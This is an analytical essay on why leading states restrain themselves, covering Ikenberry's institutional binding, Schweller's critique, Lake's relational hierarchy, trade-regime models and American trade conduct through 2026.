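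When weaker states cannot hurt the leader by resisting, they have no leverage now, because it would gain more from dominating them than from keeping the order. A leader whose lead will end still holds back because of what those states will be able to refuse it in ten years. Expected decline can therefore support a promise of restraint that present leverage could not. This requires states that the leader has dominated to remember the domination and deny it good terms once they recover. Ikenberry similarly warns American officials that other major states will treat the United States in future partly as it treats them while they are weak.

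Lock-in has to bind the weaker states too. If, after the first ten years, they used their regained strength to cut the leader's income from the order to 35 a year, the order would be worth only 448 to the leader today. A leader that faced no costly resistance would then do better by dominating while it could, which would be worth 461. The freedom to revise the bargain later makes it attractive to weaker states, but could also keep the leader from offering it.

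Ikenberry's favourite historical argument for restraint relies on the same two reasons. In 416 BC Athens demanded that the small island of Melos submit or face destruction. In Thucydides' account, the Melians replied that Athens would one day be weak and want fair treatment itself, and that an attack would turn other neutral states against it. Athens destroyed Melos anyway. In the 2019 preface, Ikenberry says he has always found the Melians' case more persuasive than the Athenians'. But both Melian arguments would fail against a state that expected never to decline and did not need anyone's goodwill.

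Restraint depends on whether leaders expect their state to decline, and they can be wrong about that in either direction. He comes close to this point when he discusses the George W. Bush administration. Some of its officials, he writes, thought American dominance might sustain itself, and anyone who believed this would value partnership and legitimacy much less. Even if they were wrong about American power, this belief could still affect what the United States did.

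A leader's prospects can also change after it has joined. Suppose it signs because it expects its lead to end, then finds a way to make the lead permanent and to dominate others without any loss to itself. In the example, breaking away would now be worth 600 and staying 500, so institutions could keep it in only if they reduced the value of leaving by more than 100.

### Schweller's criticism

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (Schweller, 2001), the realist Randall Schweller praised Ikenberry's book as a very successful first step towards explaining the restraint of victors, but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a hegemon's power. *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), a later exchange of letters, quotes his central argument that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding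 strong states". Institutions that serve strong states can use those states' power to bind weak ones, but an institution independent of strong states lacks that backing and so cannot bind them.

Schweller explained the calm of the 1990s without reference to institutional binding. He argued that the industrial democracies saw little history of imperialism in the United States and trusted it not to attack them. In his view, their institutions lasted because they were already at peace and shared many goals, so Ikenberry had mistaken an effect of peace for its cause.

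Henry Nau, a political scientist who took part in the exchange, objected that realists expect great powers to expand when they can, but the United States had continued to restrain itself. Schweller replied that it had expanded, and questioned whether its record was that of "a bound hegemon". He cited its rush to enlarge NATO and the troops it had sent to fight in Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two Balkan wars. He added that by 2002 it had forces in Afghanistan and might also send troops to Iraq.

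This evidence shows that the United States was active, but a state can expand its influence while keeping the rules it has agreed to. Some of Ikenberry's own examples are more relevant. In *America Unrivaled* (Ikenberry, 2002), he observed that the early Bush administration could walk away from agreements on climate change, the International Criminal Court, germ weapons and the trade in light arms, and suffer less than its partners did. But refusing new limits is easier than abandoning old ones, so these cases do not settle how strongly existing institutions can constrain a hegemon.

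Nau also thought that Ikenberry gave institutions too much credit. By Ikenberry's own analysis, differences in power and the types of states involved determine whether a binding order appears. Nau proposed that the shared political identity of democracies, together with power, explains both the order and its institutions. If Nau is right, a hegemon would struggle to reassure a very different kind of state by inviting it into an institution, because the trust would have to exist first.

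### Replies to the criticism

Robert Jervis, another political scientist in the exchange, conceded much of Schweller's case, including that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. But he argued that institutions may already have influenced what those leaders want and can do. He thought NATO had helped keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons by meeting many of its needs for security and status. Similarly, GATT, the postwar trade agreement, increased trade, which created more domestic support for trade and prepared the way for the stronger World Trade Organization.

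These examples are more reassuring about middling powers than about a hegemon. Jervis himself says that the power and insularity of the United States let it resist much of this influence, and that Schweller is therefore more convincing than Ikenberry. Schweller proposed a test of Jervis's idea. If institutions gradually shape what states want, members should depart from the rules less often over time, even while the hegemon is declining. If departures become more common as it declines, its power was probably the main reason members followed the rules. The test requires a declining hegemon, so it could not show in advance how well institutions would bind one whose lead was growing.

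Ikenberry softened his argument after the Iraq War. The 2019 preface separates a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, the United States had embedded itself so deeply in postwar institutions that it could not drastically break with them, or could do so only with great difficulty. In the weak version, it can break with them but will lose legitimacy and cooperation. He found the weak version somewhat more plausible because the United States had seemed willing and able to act outside the rules. He also suggests that Bush's second term can be read as a retreat from unilateral action because of its damaging consequences.

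The Trump administration's conduct led Ikenberry to make further concessions. He writes that liberal hegemony looks weaker and more conditional than the strong version implied. He concedes that he left out domestic politics, assumed the leading state would keep wanting to shape the world around it, and was perhaps too optimistic about how liberal democracies work. But he also points out that NATO had not collapsed and that most postwar institutions were still working with American participation.

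He also no longer sees evidence that agreements confine states as a constitution might. He now says they start a political process in which the leader and its partners argue within the same institutions, and domestic groups develop an interest in keeping them. Governments may gradually come to see this give and take as legitimate. He says none of these processes works automatically, and opposing forces may overcome them.

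The weak version is very close to a self-enforcing agreement, because it relies on the weaker states' leverage to restrain the hegemon. Institutions can increase that leverage by helping states respond together or by making the hegemon's economy depend more on theirs. But they cannot restrain a hegemon by threatening to withdraw cooperation it no longer needs.

In *Why American Power Endures*, Ikenberry (2022) says the American-led order is not in decline, a more confident view than in his earlier work. By the logic of *After Victory*, though, a hegemon convinced that its lead will last would have less reason to bind itself.

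It is also unclear how much unilateral action has hurt a hegemon, even one that still had partners to lose. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2002 that other states could no longer balance against the United States, but that it should still act with restraint. Critics asked why. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth recall answering that restraint would avoid the other international penalties that scholars had identified. They had to admit that they had assumed this without demonstrating it.

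## Does authority over weaker states limit the state that holds it?

According to David Lake's theory of relational hierarchy, a hegemon's authority over weaker states could restrain it, because they may stop complying if it abuses that authority. The hegemon must then force them to comply or manage without their cooperation.

Most scholars of international relations look for authority in law. Arnold Schwarzenegger, for example, gained the powers of California's governor by winning an election under the state's constitution. On this view, states have no authority over one another because no higher law appoints one to govern the others. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, argues that authority can also grow out of an exchange in which a ruler provides something valuable and the ruled come to accept a duty to obey. Domestic constitutions have no outside enforcer either, as he pointed out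 in an interview excerpted by Millennium (2012), and they bind people only as far as people accept their rules.

### How the exchange works

A state under authority accepts a duty to comply with certain commands and accepts that the dominant state may punish a refusal. Authority can therefore include coercion, as long as the subordinates generally regard it as rightful. A robber can also force a victim to hand over a wallet, but the victim has no duty to do so and will keep it if the robber looks away.

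The dominant state has to supply order by protecting its subordinates from violence, keeping their property reasonably secure and giving them reason to expect that others will honour agreements. This takes money and soldiers, and may draw the dominant state into crises where it has little at stake.

In return, the subordinate states give up control over some of their own policy. A government might agree not to ally with the dominant state's rivals, or let the dominant state station troops in its country. Hosting troops can be dangerous. When the United States attacked Iraq from Saudi territory in 1991, Saudi Arabia automatically became a target for retaliation.

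The dominant state's authority extends only to the matters that weaker states have conceded. For example, a weaker state may grant the dominant state the right to forbid it other alliances but not the right to order it into a war. In Lake's account, hierarchy increases with the number of matters on which the dominant state can legitimately give orders. Restraint means staying within the limits of this authority, and the dominant state can make its restraint more visible by giving weaker states a say in joint decisions. It also has to deliver the protection it promised, or they will withdraw recognition of its authority.

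A weaker state that stops recognizing the hegemon's authority can close the hegemon's bases on its territory, look for other allies or stay out of the hegemon's wars. The hegemon may still be able to compel it, but must spend resources to get compliance that the weaker state used to give willingly. The ability to withhold willing compliance is therefore one source of weaker states' leverage.

Other subordinates may not support a state that withdraws. Medieval merchants gained leverage over a ruler when they all stayed away, but in Lake's theory subordinate states often back the dominant state. It can punish a dissenter more easily if the others consider the punishment legitimate. In 1962 the Organization of American States declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system, with only Cuba voting against. Two years later it imposed mandatory sanctions on nearly all trade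 with Cuba. When the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic in 1965, the organisation created an Inter-American Peace Force within days, although Latin American troops never reached 14 per cent of the American number.

### Measuring hierarchy

Nobody can observe a duty directly, so Lake uses four indicators of American authority between 1950 and 2000.

| Indicator | What counts as more hierarchy | Highest score in 1995 |
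|---|---|---|
| Military bases | More American troops per head of the host's population | Panama |
| Independent alliances | Fewer alliance partners that the United States does not share | Nearly every country in the Americas and Western Europe |
| Exchange rate | A tighter link to the dollar, from a floating currency up to adopting the dollar itself | Eleven countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
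| Trade dependence | More trade with the United States, as a share of GDP, than with the other permanent members of the UN Security Council | Canada |

An American ally's alliance score is one divided by the total of the country itself plus any alliance partners it does not share with the United States. An ally with no such partners scores 1, and an ally with three scores 0.25. A country without a formal American alliance scores 0, which Lake admits is misleading for countries with close American ties, such as Israel and Saudi Arabia.

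He divides each indicator by its highest value in 1995. He combines the troop and alliance scores into an index of security hierarchy, and the exchange-rate and trade scores into an index of economic hierarchy. He then rescales each index so that the most subordinate country in 1995 scores 1. That country was Panama in security and Canada in economics.

### What the statistics show

If subordinate states receive protection, they should need to spend less on their own defence. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) tested this by comparing countries' defence spending as a share of GDP. Countries in hierarchical relationships with the United States spent significantly less than others, and Lake concluded that they appear to trade some sovereignty for protection.

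*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, describes the original test and repeats it with Lake's data. Lake used a linear regression, but the notes use a Poisson model because defence spending is heavily skewed and sometimes zero. They control for each country's wealth, democracy, military capabilities, other alliances and involvement in disputes.

| Index | Estimated coefficient | Standard error |
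|---|---|---|
| Security hierarchy | −1.46 | 0.50 |
| Economic hierarchy | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Other things being equal, a country that scored 0.1 higher on security hierarchy spent a share of GDP on defence that was about 14 per cent smaller, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 22 per cent. Economic hierarchy had no clear effect. Lake had found the same, and suggested that either his economic measures contained errors or economic subordination did not bring a guarantee of protection.

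The dominant state also seems to keep its side of the bargain in emergencies. Lake reports that dominant states are significantly more likely to join or aid a subordinate in a crisis with another state than to help a non-subordinate. They do not always help, and he thinks an unconditional guarantee would encourage subordinates to take risks that the protector would bear. Subordinates are also more likely to follow the dominant state into war, though often only symbolically. Nearly all of Latin America followed the United States into both world wars, but many of those countries contributed few or no resources.

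When Lake controls for region, the effects of hierarchy are usually no longer statistically significant. He attributes this to hierarchy being clustered in regions such as Central America, which makes its effect hard to separate from the region's. He may be right, but other differences between regions could also explain the results he gets without those controls.

Lower defence spending also has an explanation that doesn't involve authority. DiGiuseppe and Poast argue in *Arms versus Democratic Allies* that states with democratic allies can safely cut their own forces, because democracies are credible allies. Using data from 1950 to 2001, they found that alliances with democracies were associated with lower military spending. A country could rely on an American treaty for this reason without believing it had any duty to obey Washington.

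### Protection is not the same as restraint

In the Millennium excerpt, Lake says that dominant states are "less likely to abuse the authority" that subordinates have given them. The four effects he summarises in his 2009 article are lower defence spending, more trade, more help in crises and more support in war. None of these is direct evidence of restraint, because none measures how often a dominant state exceeds its authority.

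Low defence spending by subordinates does not usually show that they trust the hegemon not to attack them. Most countries could not afford an army able to stop the United States, so their spending mainly reflects how much they fear other states. A country that feels safe from its neighbours could cut its army and still worry about its protector.

Help in a crisis is also weak evidence of restraint, because a hegemon has reason to defend even a country it exploits, to keep a rival from taking over the bases or the trade. A study of restraint would have to compare how often the dominant state intervened, seized assets or overrode agreed limits in subordinate countries and in otherwise similar independent ones.

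Some of Lake's examples count against the idea that authority restrains the hegemon. Panama had the highest security score in 1995, six years after the United States used its bases there to overthrow and seize the country's leader, Manuel Noriega. Lake also writes that the United States disciplined North American subordinates, a category that includes Central America and the Caribbean, when they "threatened to leave the informal empire". Such interventions could be legitimate in his theory if enough other subordinates accepted them, but that legitimacy would not protect a country that wanted the hegemon to leave it alone.

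### Voice and common interests

US relations with Western Europe and Japan are better examples of a hegemon accepting limits. Lake (2020), in *Whither the Liberal International Order?*, largely accepts Ikenberry's account of how post-war institutions restrained the United States by giving other members some voice. Lake argues that this limit made American authority legitimate, turning what might have looked like coercion into "rightful rule".

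Other things besides voice helped the arrangement work. By about 1947 the United States, Western Europe and Japan all believed the Soviet Union threatened them. American aid helped rebuild the European and Japanese economies, and access to the American market gave these countries a reason to favour open trade. The United States also persuaded centrist and centre-right governments to adopt policies it wanted. Lake writes that American rule was "invisible" because voters in these countries now largely wanted what the United States wanted.

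The post-war decades are a weaker test of whether authority restrains a hegemon than periods when its subordinates disagree with it. When subordinates already want what the hegemon wants, it gives up little by consulting them. They also have little reason to refuse its orders, so it rarely has occasion to punish them.

American and European interests diverged after the Cold War. Europe concentrated on its own integration, while the United States tried to extend its authority in the Middle East, mostly by force and without lasting institutions. By 2020 the Trump administration had left the Paris climate agreement, blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's dispute body and stopped contributing to the World Health Organization. Lake thinks the administration saw such institutions as irritating constraints and no longer as a source of legitimacy. He does not think one president caused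 the change. Lake (2018) argues in *International Legitimacy Lost?* that American and allied interests had been drifting apart for decades, and that a populist and nationalist coalition had formed against the internationalists who had long prevailed in the United States.

If he is right, the restraint depended on conditions that the institutions did not control. Legitimacy may have made cooperation easier while interests converged, but it did not stop the United States from acting alone once its government saw less value in cooperating.

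### Can anyone observe legitimacy?

Lake infers legitimacy partly from the absence of resistance. If a government trades mainly with the United States for decades without diversifying, he takes this as tacit acceptance of American influence. This makes Canada's score hard to interpret. Canada trades heavily with the United States at least partly because it borders a very large market, and it would probably do so whether or not Canadians thought Washington had a right to their obedience.

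Bargaining power can produce the same behaviour as authority. A weak state that badly needs an alliance will accept lopsided terms and stick to them because leaving would be worse, whether or not it feels any duty. The early history of NATO fits this explanation at least as well as Lake's. The United States pressed its allies to spend more on defence, and members had to justify any shortfall in an annual review. Lake himself recounts that the United States also used the threat of German rearmament to extend its control over the alliance. Allies that accepted a duty to contribute should have needed less pressure.

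Lake replies that his indicators capture relationships that subordinates can largely choose, since governments can refuse bases or float their currencies. Where they accept American troops for many years and build them into their own defence plans, he thinks it reasonable to call the resulting influence authority. Other states' support for punishing a dissenter is further evidence, since they are not under attack themselves. But he also describes the Organization of American States as largely an instrument of the United States, so its votes on Cuba and the Dominican Republic are weaker evidence than an independent body's would be.

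Lake's four indicators cannot distinguish states that obey out of duty from those that obey only out of fear or need. Observing how subordinate states act when the hegemon cannot easily see or punish them would be more informative. States that feel a duty should still comply, at least when compliance requires little sacrifice, while the others should stop.

### Can subordinates leave?

Withdrawing compliance can restrain a hegemon only if subordinate states are able to do it. Some have done so. The United States had to give up its bases in Saudi Arabia, and Mexico formally left the main inter-American defence pact in 2004. American economic hierarchy over Western Europe had disappeared by the mid-1970s, partly because the United States itself abandoned fixed exchange rates. Cuba, by contrast, faced decades of American sanctions. The right to leave seems to have depended a good deal on a country's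 location and on what the United States feared would follow.

Consent may be missing at the start too. MacDonald (2017), in *Embedded authority*, notes that Lake's earlier book conceded that voluntarily negotiated hierarchies might place an almost prohibitive burden on dominant states. In such cases Lake had emphasised "coercion by technologically superior polities". MacDonald thinks that authority between states relies less on written rules than on informal practices and subtle manipulation, often through local intermediaries.

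Lake's later book, *Indirect Rule* (Lake, 2024), focuses on such intermediaries. It describes how the dominant state supports a sympathetic group inside a weaker country, and that group adopts the policies the dominant state prefers. The book covers Central America and the Caribbean in the early twentieth century, Western Europe after 1945 and the Arab Middle East since 1979.

This helps answer the objection that American subordinates often resent the United States. As Fordham explains in a review, when a foreign power supports one faction, that faction's opponents end up worse off and become hostile to the foreign power. The government complies willingly, but many of its citizens do not. Fordham finds this mechanism persuasive but thinks the case studies suggest other processes were also involved.

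Indirect rule changes who can restrain the hegemon. The faction in power has some leverage, because the hegemon would lose its preferred policies if the faction fell or changed sides. Keeping the faction in power can be expensive, and the faction may draw the hegemon into conflicts it would rather avoid. But the rest of the country can't stop complying without first defeating a government that has foreign support. The hegemon has to satisfy a small group of allies, who may depend on it for survival and be unable to object when it mistreats everyone else.

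### If coercion became cheap

Lake's argument for restraint assumes that a hegemon needs fewer resources when weaker states comply willingly than when it forces them to. *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (Lake, 1996) supplies the concepts needed to examine this assumption. A state that relies on a partner risks opportunism, in which the partner deserts it, exploits it or drags it into a war. Tighter control reduces this risk but increases the governance costs of running the relationship, such as those of watching the partner, administering its affairs and using force against resistance. Lake argues that states weigh governance costs against the risk of opportunism when choosing between an equal alliance, an empire and the arrangements in between.

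In a protectorate, the dominant state controls its partner's security policy but not its domestic affairs.

| Arrangement | Cost of opportunism | Governance cost | Total | Total if governance becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 40 | 5 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Protectorate | 20 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| Empire | 5 | 60 | 65 | 11 |

The dominant state prefers a protectorate at first, but comes to prefer an empire once governance takes a tenth of the resources, even though its partner has become no less reliable.

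Lake illustrated the theory by comparing American relations with Western Europe to Soviet relations with Eastern Europe after the Second World War. Wikisum's *Lake*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the article, attributes the Soviet Union's informal empire to low governance costs and a high risk of opportunism. According to the same notes, the theory is hard to test because nobody can observe what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

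Cheaper governance also reduces what a hegemon can credibly promise. Let c be its yearly income if weaker states comply willingly while it spends nothing on protecting them and exploits them without restraint. Suppose it could force them to provide everything they now provide willingly, at a governance cost of g a year. Its income without their consent would then be d = c − g, so their leverage, c − d, would equal g. By the earlier formula, it could credibly promise to give up at most δg a year for protection and restraint. If δ is 0.9, reducing the governance cost from 20 to 2 lowers that maximum from 18 to 1.8.

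However, the technology that makes coercion cheaper may also make protection cheaper. Lake points out that the most expensive means of keeping order, such as ships, aircraft and regional bases, can serve several subordinate states at once. He expects such savings to let a dominant state offer more order or demand less sovereignty in return.

Cheaper protection would help with the hegemon's promise to protect its subordinates, but not with its promise to refrain from exploiting them. Suppose keeping both promises costs the hegemon 18 a year, made up of 10 spent on protection and 8 in forgone gains from exploitation. If both protection and coercion become ten times cheaper, protection costs 1, but refraining still costs 8. The hegemon can now credibly promise at most 1.8, so it would go on defending its subordinates against other states but would have no reason to stop exploiting them itself.

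AI is one technology that might make surveillance, administration and force cheaper together. But people who obey under compulsion may still work less well, hide what they know or avoid taking the initiative. If forced compliance were worth 10 a year less to the hegemon than willing compliance, and governance cost 2, the weaker states' leverage would be 12. The hegemon could then credibly give up 10.8 a year, which would cover the 9 that protection and restraint now cost. Once coercion is cheap, the hegemon's restraint depends on how much of what it wants only willing partners can provide.

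## When does a leading state keep rules it could drop?

Even a very strong state has usually needed willing partners in foreign trade. Since the late 1940s the United States has traded under rules that limit how far it can use its size against smaller countries, first under GATT and from 1995 in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Since 2017 it has ignored or disabled many of those rules. Economists have modelled when a leading country would do this, and we can compare their predictions with American conduct.

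An older view, hegemonic stability theory, holds that open trade depends on one very strong state. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Depression of the 1930s destabilised the world economy because no country would stabilise it, for example by keeping its market open and lending in bad times. Every country benefits from such services whether or not it helps to provide them, so most leave them to others. A hegemon gets a large enough share of the benefit to provide them alone. This suggests that trade should become less open as the hegemon declines. Robert Keohane objected in 1984 that rules are easier to maintain than to create, and that the trade rules had survived the relative decline of the United States in the 1970s.

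Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025) modelled this dispute as a game in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* and found that Kindleberger was right about creating rules and Keohane was partly right about keeping them.

### How the trade model works

In each period one country leads, and it alone chooses how the world trades. It can choose a rules-based regime like the WTO's, in which tariff cuts must be reciprocal and a cut offered to one member applies to all. Or it can choose a power-based regime, in which it bargains with each country separately and uses its size to get better terms.

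Carvalho and colleagues use the word "hegemon" more narrowly than most writers, and distinguish it from a merely "dominant" leader by how smaller countries react when there are no rules. To sell to a very large market, a small country's firms invest in exports, and its other industries shrink. The country can then hardly manage without that market, so the leader can reopen the deal and demand more. A hegemon is so large that its partners could end up worse off than if they had never traded with it. Without rules, they foresee this and stay out. Rules are therefore the hegemon's best choice, because they persuade smaller countries to take part.

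A dominant leader can exploit its partners too, but they still gain something from trading with it, so they take part even without rules. In the short run, the leader earns more by dropping the rules, though every other state prefers to keep them.

A leader's position changes by chance. A hegemon either stays one or becomes merely dominant. A dominant leader can stay dominant, become a hegemon or lose its place to another dominant country. Replacing power with rules costs the leader a sum K, because it has to set up institutions and bring other countries in. Keeping or dropping existing rules costs nothing extra.

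Leaders in this model consider only the regime they inherit, their current position and what they expect to happen next, so nobody punishes a country for past actions. A leader that drops the rules therefore suffers only if it later has to live without them, whereas in the repeated-dealing model its partners would stop cooperating with it.

### Who creates rules, and who keeps them

A hegemon that inherits rules always keeps them, since it gains nothing by dropping them now or later. A dominant leader that inherits a power-based regime never replaces it with rules, however small K, the burden of doing so, is. If dominant leaders could be relied on to restore the rules, each would do better to enjoy its advantage for now and leave that burden to its successor. Therefore, only a hegemon can create rules.

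A dominant leader that inherits rules may keep them for two reasons. It may lose the lead, and without rules it would then be a weaker state in a regime based on power. It may also become a hegemon, in which case it would need rules again and have to pay K to restore them if it had dropped them.

These reasons are strong enough only if leaders are patient, the lead changes hands often enough and K is moderate. When K is close to zero, hegemons restore the rules whenever they lead and dominant leaders drop them whenever they lead, because the damage is easy to repair. When K is very large, not even a hegemon will restore the rules. In some of these cases, leaders would still maintain rules that an exceptional event, such as a great war, had put in place.

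The following example uses the payoffs from the paper's simulation, multiplied by 100, but simplifies how the lead changes. Two countries each earn 100 a year under rules. Without rules, a dominant leader earns 110 and the other country earns 80. The two swap places with the same probability each year, neither ever becomes a hegemon, and rebuilding the rules costs too much for either to do it. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, keeping the rules forever is worth 1,000 to the leader.

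| Yearly chance of losing the lead | Value to the leader of keeping the rules | Value of dropping them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1,000 | 973 |
| 20 per cent | 1,000 | 983 |
| 5 per cent | 1,000 | 1,029 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The leader keeps the rules if its yearly chance of losing the lead is at least one in nine, but its patience matters just as much. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.5, dropping the rules is worth 205 and keeping them is worth 200, even if the leader has a 50% chance of losing its place each year.

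### A leader with no successor and no need of partners

Carvalho and colleagues prove a general version of the example's result, which they call enduring dominance. If countries care even slightly less about the future than the present, no dominant leader keeps the rules once its chance of staying dominant is close enough to certainty.

A hegemon in their sense would still keep the rules, because without them it would have nobody to trade with. In their simulation, a hegemon that chooses power over rules earns nothing that year. A larger lead can therefore make rules safer in this model, as Ikenberry also argued, but only because smaller countries are too afraid of the leader to trade with it without rules, and the leader loses when they stay away.

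Their model does not include a leader that can do without trade, or one whose lead is certain to last forever. To extend the model to such a leader, we can also assume that the leader earns 110 a year by making what it needs at home or seizing it, whether or not anyone trades with it.

| | Leader may lose its lead | Leader will never lose its lead |
|---|---|---|
| It needs smaller countries to take part | Keeps the rules | Keeps the rules |
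| It does not need them | May keep rules it inherits, but will not create any | Drops the rules |

The bottom right-hand cell extends the analysis to a case the paper does not cover. A leader in that cell gets 1,100 by dropping the rules and 1,000 by keeping them, and later events don't change the comparison. The bottom left-hand cell is close to a case the paper covers, in which hegemons have no short-run preference for rules. Nobody would create rules in that case, but leaders might keep rules they had inherited to protect themselves after losing the lead.

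A leader might also use a power-based regime to prolong its lead. Carvalho and colleagues tested this by letting a dominant leader remove all risk of being replaced if it chose power. Rules still survived under nearly the same conditions as before, because the leader expected to become a hegemon one day and wanted to avoid having to rebuild them then. The leader loses this reason to keep the rules if it will never need smaller countries to take part.

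The model assumes that a hegemon that has chosen rules keeps them at least until the next period, even though it would gain by reopening deals after its partners had invested. The model therefore explains which regime a hegemon would choose, but not what stops it from cheating within that regime.

### Promising to coerce less

In the work of Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, smaller countries can protect themselves before the hegemon makes any demands. Their 2023 paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, studies how a state turns trade and finance into political power. The state threatens to cut off foreign firms unless they make concessions, such as paying more or giving up a rival's technology. Firms comply only if they end up at least as well off as they would be without access. The hegemon's power is the difference between what they earn with access and what they would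 earn without it. If a second hegemon offered all the same things, the first could not extract any payment.

A sequel, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), adds governments that anticipate the threat. Its main case is an international payment system, which becomes more useful as more banks join it. Each government first decides how far to let its banks rely on the hegemon's system, and the hegemon then makes its demands.

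Suppose a country's banks earn 100 a year using the hegemon's system. If the hegemon cut them off while their home system was still small, they would earn 60. With a well-developed home system and no access to the hegemon's, they would earn 70. Once the banks depend on the hegemon, it can demand 40 a year. Their government foresees that they would be left with 60, so it builds up the home system and keeps the banks out of the hegemon's, and the hegemon gets nothing. If the hegemon could make a binding promise to take only 20, the banks would keep 80 and their government would let them join.

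Clayton and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, the hegemon and the other countries all gain if the hegemon promises to take a small enough share. The hegemon would therefore value international rules even if they constrained nobody else. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, similarly describes the postwar institutions as devices that kept the United States from exploiting its position so much that other countries would refuse to take part.

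Clayton and colleagues assume that the hegemon keeps this promise. Extending the example to repeated dealings shows when it would want to. Once the banks depended on it, the hegemon could break the promise and take 40 a year until their country had built a home system, after which it would get nothing. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 200, while breaking it is worth 187 if the home system takes six years to build and 209 if it takes seven. The promise is therefore credible only if other countries can replace the hegemon's system fairly quickly.

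Countries that depend on a hegemon may not have to replace everything it supplies to weaken its power over them. In Clayton and colleagues' model, a hegemon that controls 95 per cent of an input has much more power than one that controls 85 per cent, because the extra 10 per cent from other suppliers could keep a medium-sized economy going. They estimate that the United States and its partners often supply more than 80 or 90 per cent of the international financial services a country uses. For those countries, even a little diversification could make American threats much weaker.

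### American conduct since 2017

The United States has gone furthest in disabling the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. It began blocking appointments under President Obama. Since 2019 the body has had fewer than the three members it needs to hear a case, and it now has none. A government that loses a dispute can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

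The United States is still blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed on 24 November 2026 that members start filling the vacancies. It was making the proposal for the 102nd time. The United States refused, saying that the Appellate Body had created obligations members never agreed to, and referred to a list of 56 examples it had presented the month before.

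In 2025 President Trump went further, using emergency powers to impose tariffs that differed from country to country. The Supreme Court struck them down six to three on 20 February 2026 (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). The administration then found other legal grounds for its tariffs (Kurtzleben, 2026, *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*). By November, Brazilian goods faced additional duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, with some exemptions, under a law that lets the government act against foreign practices it considers unfair.

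The National Security Strategy of December 2025 declared that the United States would no longer hold up the whole world order. It also aimed to keep the country the richest and strongest in the world for decades. In January 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the United Nations climate convention. Later that month Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally.

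These actions differ as evidence about promises. Leaving an organisation by the agreed procedure breaks no promise, and many of the 66 organisations had placed few limits on American power. The United States also remains in the WTO. Demanding an ally's territory is more serious because it concerns a promise to refrain, which is the harder kind to enforce.

### Decline, domestic politics or rules that never bound

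Mattoo and Staiger (2019) argued in *Trade Wars* that the early tariffs made sense as part of a move by the United States from bargaining based on rules to bargaining based on power. Carvalho and colleagues connect this move to the country's relative decline. The American share of world output had fallen from its post-war peak to 26 per cent by 2023, when China's was 17 per cent. They think the United States is now a dominant leader with little chance of becoming a hegemon again.

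The timing does not fit well, because the United States' economic lead over the second-largest economy was no larger when it helped to found the WTO in 1995 than it is now. That year the United States produced about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, and Japan produced about 18 per cent. China may still worry American officials more than Japan did, because it is a military rival and could grow much further.

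Decline also gives a leading state a reason to keep rules, but Carvalho and colleagues explain why the United States might not be persuaded by it. The United States may expect to share the lead with China, and rules are harder to sustain when two large countries lead together. Each gains by exploiting its market power while the other refrains. If one of them could uphold the rules alone, each would be tempted to leave that to the other. A leader that expects the rules to collapse anyway has less reason to preserve them now.

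A later paper, *Sustaining International Rules in a Multipolar World* (Carvalho, Goulart and colleagues, 2026), found that when a few countries share the lead, they will keep rules if they expect to share it only briefly and have a strong enough chance of becoming hegemon. In a more fragmented world, rules are more likely to last if countries expect to go on sharing the lead. Leading states that expect to decline may therefore keep rules or drop them, depending on what they think will replace their lead. This makes the theory hard to test against a single case.

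Domestic politics explains some of the record better than relative power does. Frieden points out that groups within a country disagree about its interests, so its foreign policy depends on which of them governs. He adds that the domestic support trade builds can also unravel, because each loss of trade weakens the groups that would defend the rest. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump, while its relative power did not change nearly that fast. But presidents of both parties have blocked the Appellate Body, which suggests a cause more lasting than one president's views.

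A third reading is that the rules never bound the United States. According to a lecture abstract published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, there has been "no real attempt to enforce the rules against the US". This reading has some support. At the meeting in November 2026, the United States was still reporting on how it would carry out a ruling on Japanese steel that the WTO adopted in 2001.

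The United States has sometimes complied when others could hurt it. In 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against President George W. Bush's steel tariffs, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. The ruling made retaliation lawful, and the threat of it was probably a large part of why he complied. The long American campaign against the Appellate Body also suggests that its rulings mattered, since a government that could ignore them without consequence would have had little reason to shut it down.

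The evidence best fits the view that rules moderately constrained the United States as long as breaking them would have seriously hurt the country and enough people at home wanted to keep them. Relative decline may have weakened both conditions, but it cannot explain the sudden reversals.

### Did other states' responses change American policy?

Other members have achieved little so far by invoking the rules. Most of the WTO's members, 132 in all, are asking for new judges, but the United States loses almost nothing by refusing them. Some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined and so is not bound. When Brazil asked for a panel to examine the new duties, the United States objected and the members put the matter off. Brazil can ask again, and WTO rules make a second request very hard to block, but the United States could still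 appeal any ruling to the empty Appellate Body. Reform has been slow too. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes a two-day meeting that ended with no decision on the proposals before it.

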